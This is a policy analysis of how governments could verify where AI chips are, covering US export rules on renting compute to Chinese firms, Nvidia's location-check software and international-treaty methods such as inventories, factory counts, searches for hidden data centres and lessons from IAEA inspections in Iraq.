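Location checks don't address Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. BIS deals with this in a separate rule. The administration announced the rule on 16 November, according to UA.News' *Nvidia expands export controls on AI chips*, and it took effect three days later.

The rule requires a licence for shipments to data centres that rent a lot of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. A data centre may also need a licence if it starts serving such a company with chips it already has (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A server can therefore come under the licence requirement without moving, if its operator takes on such a customer.

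Before this, Nvidia had reportedly told cloud providers to keep at least 51 percent of their computing services with customers outside China. That guideline is far looser than the rule. A neocloud with 10,000 H100s in one data centre could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still satisfy the guideline, but the rule starts to apply at the computing power of roughly 750 H100s. Fleet Intelligence wouldn't reveal that the neocloud had passed that threshold.

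BIS controls this kind of rental through its authority over the chips. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce license remote access directly where it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill stalled in the Senate. Nvidia supports legislation that would give the November rule an explicit legal basis. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that the rule led Nvidia to stop shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

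### Whether location checks make chips less secure

In August 2025, Nvidia argued against proposals to build kill switches into exported chips. It said the switches would give hackers a way in and that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

This is a strong argument against a kill switch but a much weaker one against a location check. An attacker who stole the means to use a kill switch could shut down data centres in many countries at once, and even a rare false alarm might disable an honest owner's machines. A location check only requires the chip to sign a random number and send it back, without accepting any command that changes how it works. Nvidia's own agent shows that a company can collect location and health data without a remote off switch.

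The agent still poses some risk because it is extra software on every server and has to communicate with the outside world. Security specialists cited by TRT World think a location check can protect both the chip and its owner's confidential data, but whether a particular product does depends on how well its developers build it. The June amendment would require Commerce to examine whether later enhancements introduce new vulnerabilities and to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. Outside researchers should be able to attack the system before BIS relies on it.

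China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States backdoor access to secure systems. Nvidia denies that they could.

Publishing the agent's code partly addresses the regulator's concerns, because Chinese engineers can see what the agent reads and sends. But they can't use that code to rule out hidden functions in the chip's firmware. A promise from the manufacturer is unlikely to satisfy a government that already distrusts it. A Chinese operator could block the agent's outgoing messages, but then its chips would stop reporting.

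The dispute could also affect legal exports. The 2025 bill applied to controlled chips going to any foreign country, so a licensed H200 for a Chinese customer would have needed location verification. Beijing might then tell companies not to buy it. Nvidia would lose little at present because it has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, but this could become important if those sales resumed. The June version would let Commerce choose different mechanisms for different regions, although a Chinese regulator might dislike an American audit just as much.

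### Cost and lost sales

According to Eastland, Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had earlier argued that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia has since undermined the claim about feasibility by requiring customers to use software that can track chips. The claim that tracking is untested is still partly right, because Nvidia has published no test of Fleet Intelligence's accuracy on chips at independently confirmed sites.

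Apart from audits and investigations of failed checks, the direct cost of verifying locations looks modest, because Nvidia's software is free and landmark servers are cheap compared with the chips. If the law let companies choose their method, a small neocloud could use software, while a company with sensitive, isolated sites could pay for inspections.

Lost sales could cost much more. A foreign buyer that dislikes American monitoring could choose chips from another country, and the United States would lose the sale and not know where the computing power went. Few large buyers can probably switch completely today, given Nvidia's market share, but that may change.

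The June amendment includes a waiver for this situation. Commerce could suspend the requirement if it unduly burdened US competitiveness and was inconsistent with national security, and if other export-control powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions make a quick waiver unlikely, so an exporter could lose customers well before Commerce acted.

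Some countries' privacy laws also restrict what data companies can send abroad, and an agent that reports to an American cloud service may breach them. The amendment would have Commerce explain how the requirement applies in such countries and allow different approaches where necessary. An audit by a local firm might be easier there than a continuous data feed.

### Deterrence and freer exports

Supporters of the Act want smugglers to expect detection. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, argues that the Act would protect American industry and limit China's access to critical computing power. A location check can make it harder for a front company to keep buying chips, though it can't physically stop a smuggler from taking one to China.

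The Super Micro case illustrates how much that might be worth. Suppose the $2.5 billion worth of servers had arrived evenly over two years, and the seller had a rule to stop shipping if the first chips hadn't sent valid, fast replies within six months. The buyer could have diverted about $625 million in servers, a quarter of the total, before shipments stopped. That is still a large loss, and a buyer who knew the rule could place bigger orders at the start. But the seller could have noticed that something was wrong without visiting a warehouse.

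This example depends on attestation, a deadline for the first reply, and a seller that actually stops shipping. Nvidia hasn't announced that combination, and the June amendment doesn't require it. The deterrent would be weaker if a company could submit its own inventory instead, or if an auditor checked only labels. The methods Commerce chooses for risky buyers would therefore matter more than the general requirement to have a method.

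Supporters also argue that better checks could lead to freer exports. The 2025 bill says that such checks could allow more flexible controls and larger, faster shipments to more partner countries. For example, an honest neocloud in Malaysia might accept monitoring in return for a quicker licence, and BIS would then learn more about the chips after delivery.

However, neither version of the bill guarantees that bargain. Each asks Commerce only to recommend changes that might give countries or companies more flexibility. A company could install the software, pass every check and still face the same licence requirement. If Congress wants buyers to cooperate, it could set out in advance what they would gain, such as a fixed time limit on licence decisions for buyers with a year of successful checks.

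BIS would also need to be able to trust the results. Nvidia makes most of the chips, runs the attestation service and supplies the location software. Its revenue also depends on continued exports. It doesn't charge for Fleet Intelligence, but it would benefit if good results helped its customers obtain more chips. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by running some landmark servers itself and sending inspectors to a random sample of the chips that Fleet Intelligence reports to be in the right place.

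## Registries under an international agreement

Under export controls, a government checks companies and can fine them or cut off their chip supply. If rival states agreed to limit their AI development, each would have to check the other. No such agreement exists, but several groups have worked out how states might verify one. A United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI (2025) includes the size and speed of a party's computing resources among the claims that others may want to check. Checking these would require an inventory of chips.

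### When a state is being checked

A government may be able to alter a landlord's lease, a carrier's tracking data and a customs record, which a dishonest company can't easily do. It also controls the network that carries a landmark server's messages, and if it has chip factories, it can make chips that never appear in any sales ledger. Comparing records works well against a smuggler, but a government's records may match only because officials coordinated them.

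Device keys are also much less useful. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It assumes that each state colludes with all its companies. Neither side would trust a chip made by the other, even after inspecting it. BIS might accept Nvidia's attestation for a data centre in Malaysia, but Chinese inspectors in Virginia would have little reason to, because an American company certified the keys. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei's chips in China. Cankaya therefore treats seals and keys as extra protection and relies on guards, cameras and inspections.

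A state that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid being caught even once. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain, a detection chance above 10 percent is enough to deter it. But deterring a state that expected a decisive military advantage would take a much higher chance of detection.

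### Confirming a declared inventory

Checking the chips that a state admits to having is mostly a larger version of a data-centre audit:

1. The state makes a baseline declaration, which lists every chip's model, identifier and site on a cut-off date.
2. Inspectors visit the sites, compare the hardware with the list, and attach tags or seals.
3. They return to test random samples, sometimes at short notice, and cameras watch the hardware between visits.
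4. The state gives notice before it moves or scraps a chip, and inspectors confirm what left one site and what arrived at the other.

If a state declares 2 million chips and later removes 10,000, inspectors who test 598 chips chosen at random from the declaration have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip, according to the sampling formula used for a single data centre. An international agency could test that many. But if the state never declared those 10,000 chips, even testing all 2 million declared chips would not reveal them.

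Repairs would complicate the sealing, because many of them would break a seal. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, technicians would replace about 9,000 of the 2 million chips annually, or 25 a day. The agreement would need a procedure for these repairs, such as filming each replacement and keeping the failed chip until the next inspection, so that a state could not disguise removals as repairs.

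Registering chips and verifying their locations would be easier if the chips were at fewer sites. *Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a deal in which the United States and China move nearly all their chips to licensed data centres that both countries can audit. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready.

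### How ready the methods are

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI's catalogue of verification methods, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. Remote location checks would need better protection for device keys. A secure processor added to existing chips to monitor their activity could probably be designed and tested in under two years. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work and have strong precedents. Most of the other methods need years of research. These estimates date from late 2024.

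*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Much of the technology still has to be built or tested against serious attacks.

Several layers of verification are useful because a violator has to get past all of them. If each of six independent layers had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 88 percent. In practice the layers wouldn't be fully independent, since a government that can intimidate witnesses can probably also tamper with equipment.

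### Counting what the factories made

To find undeclared chips, inspectors need evidence from outside the declaration. MIRI's catalogue recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and the data centres may be hard to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors who know how many chips the factories produced can subtract the declared and scrapped ones and look for the rest. For a country without advanced factories, they would start from imports.

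This calculation depends on knowing how many chips worked. Chip factories discard some of what they make, and outsiders rarely know how much. If a factory makes a million good chips a year and falsely reports 5 percent of them as defective, 50,000 working chips go uncounted. Inspectors would therefore have to watch chips being tested and rejects being destroyed. This matters most for chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make, because Nvidia's sales records don't cover them and the United States would have no independent count.

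Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track production, but only three include inspections of chip factories. Without these inspections, a registry of new chips could depend on figures from the state being checked.

Factory inspections also can't account for chips made before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, apparently measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to a company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million are held by smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the remaining chips and leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which they use as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest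 possible hidden cluster.

Smuggling makes China's stock especially uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled. If China declared 500,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the United States couldn't tell from this estimate whether the declaration was complete or left out more than two-thirds of the smuggled computing power.

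### Searching for hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer recognise it. They give no probabilities, but their conclusions differ sharply by size:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible outside | If nobody conceals it | If the state conceals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but can't be ruled out |
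| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Mostly detectable | Can't be ruled out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Hard to distinguish | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-metre container | No distinctive sign | No distinctive sign |

The 10 MW limit for satellite images comes from one public test. A program by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, which are too few to establish where detection fails. Intelligence agencies may do much better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is hiding the site. A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms, as location checks do.

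Power records have similar limits. A data centre draws high, steady power, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At 0.1 MW, a hidden site would also resemble millions of ordinary commercial customers. Inspectors would need the utility's cooperation to see the records, and the state under inspection may own the utility.

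These limits are a serious problem for agreements that cover small clusters. One of the eight proposals would monitor anything with the computing power of 16 or more H100s, which fit in two servers. Two others would license clusters of at least about 100 or 1,000 H100s. Satellite detection becomes unreliable while clusters are still 10 to 600 times larger than these thresholds.

A state could also divide a large project among small sites. According to MIRI's catalogue, several groups of around 5,000 chips might carry out one large training run together. Rahman (2026) similarly notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could arrange their hardware to stay outside registration requirements. Counting chips at the factory helps because splitting 10,000 chips among ten sites leaves just as many unaccounted for as keeping them at one.

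*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a state would be more likely to hide chips underground or in a disguised industrial building than on the seabed. Large training runs need constant repairs, so a sealed capsule would need a lot of spare equipment. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. The paper also finds that satellites are most useful for detecting underwater data centers during construction and maintenance, when ships have to lay cables and lower the capsules.

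Baker and colleagues suggest checking that builders don't add hidden rooms to declared data centres. They also suggest asking the suppliers of other specialised equipment, such as transformers and chillers, what they have sold, because a state that smuggled its chips might still have bought this equipment openly.

People may be the best source for sites that satellites miss. If 200 people know about a secret data centre and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18 percent. A government can lower these chances by threatening its staff, so an agreement would have to offer witnesses protection abroad.

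*Introducing Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips by combining such methods. The estimate assumes that they can use customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and the scenario assumes that the US government makes only good decisions. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 percent would be about 300,000, enough for thirty hidden sites of 10,000 each. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips already smuggled into China is about twice that, though China might declare many of them.

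### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have already dealt with a state whose declaration was accurate but incomplete. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to declare its nuclear material. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and confirmed that the declared reactor fuel was there.

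After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, including electromagnetic separators at Tarmiya, a site Iraq had never declared as nuclear. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections didn't cover. The earlier inspections had been right about the fuel, but they had tested only the existence of what Iraq declared, not the completeness of its declaration.

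The routine inspections had some value, because they made the declared fuel a risky source of uranium for a bomb. That probably helps to explain why Iraq had been building a secret source. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a bomb from the declared fuel, and planned to extract the uranium between inspections, but the war interrupted the work.

The IAEA changed its approach in the following years. In 1992, its board reaffirmed that inspectors could request special inspections at undeclared places, and it asked states to provide building designs much earlier. Inspectors began taking swabs to look for traces of secret nuclear work, and the agency made more use of satellite images and intelligence from member states. The Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997, expanded what states declare to include uranium mines, some research and the manufacture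 of enrichment equipment. It also lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

The agency's annual conclusion about a state depends on which agreements the state has. If the state has only the standard agreement, the agency can conclude that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the state also has the protocol, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, once it has finished a broader evaluation and found no sign of undeclared material. An agency for AI chips should likewise report separately on the declared inventory and on its search for undeclared chips.

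The new powers still depend on consent. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

Iraq also illustrates the opposite mistake. Before the 2003 invasion, the US government claimed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, but inspectors never found any. Cankaya cites this failure as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence. A broken seal or a mismatched record could come from cheating or from a fault, so the two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate and what would settle the question.

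### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Chips are easier to track than nuclear material in some ways. They are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas a plant that processes uranium in bulk has to measure it, and small measurement errors add up. AI chips also come from a few very complex factories, and a hidden stock loses value as newer models appear.

Inspectors can swab a room for uranium dust and detect enrichment after the equipment has gone. AI chips leave no such trace, so inspectors who arrive after the servers have been removed may be unable to tell the room from any other empty room with a strong power supply.

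The amount that matters is also less clear for chips than for nuclear material. The IAEA plans its inspections around fixed quantities, such as 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is roughly what a first bomb might need. Chips have no agreed equivalent, and the number needed to train a dangerous AI system could fall as training methods improve. So an inspection plan designed to detect 10,000 missing chips might be inadequate a few years later.

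The parties would also differ from those in the standard nuclear agreements, which cover states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China have nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they have offered. An AI agreement between them would require each to accept far more inspection than it does under the nuclear system.

### Military sites and secrets

Neither country would readily let the other's inspectors into a military or intelligence data centre. But if an agreement exempted these sites, a country that wanted to cheat could easily hide chips there. As one compromise, inspectors could stay outside and count the hardware that enters and leaves, but they would first need a reliable count of what was already inside.

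Even civilian inspections could expose trade secrets, customer data and security weaknesses. Cankaya proposes sensors that send the inspecting side only an alarm. Cankaya would also let the host require inspection teams with members from different backgrounds, who would watch one another. The added equipment should ideally cost less than 1 percent of the price of the hardware it monitors.

The registry would be sensitive too, because a full list of sites would help an enemy choose targets. Cankaya proposes a technique to protect records of computing work, which could also protect a registry. The state would give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry but keep the entry secret. Inspectors would pick fingerprints at random, and the state would reveal the matching entries so that inspectors could confirm they had not changed since the declaration. Most addresses would stay secret,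 though inspectors would gradually learn more of them.

Countries could test some of this before signing any treaty. Avellar and Grunewald see export-control checks as a way to try out methods for future agreements, although those checks involve companies rather than hostile governments. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In a useful early exercise, each country would declare one civilian data centre, hide a few servers elsewhere on the site, and let the other's inspectors try to find them.
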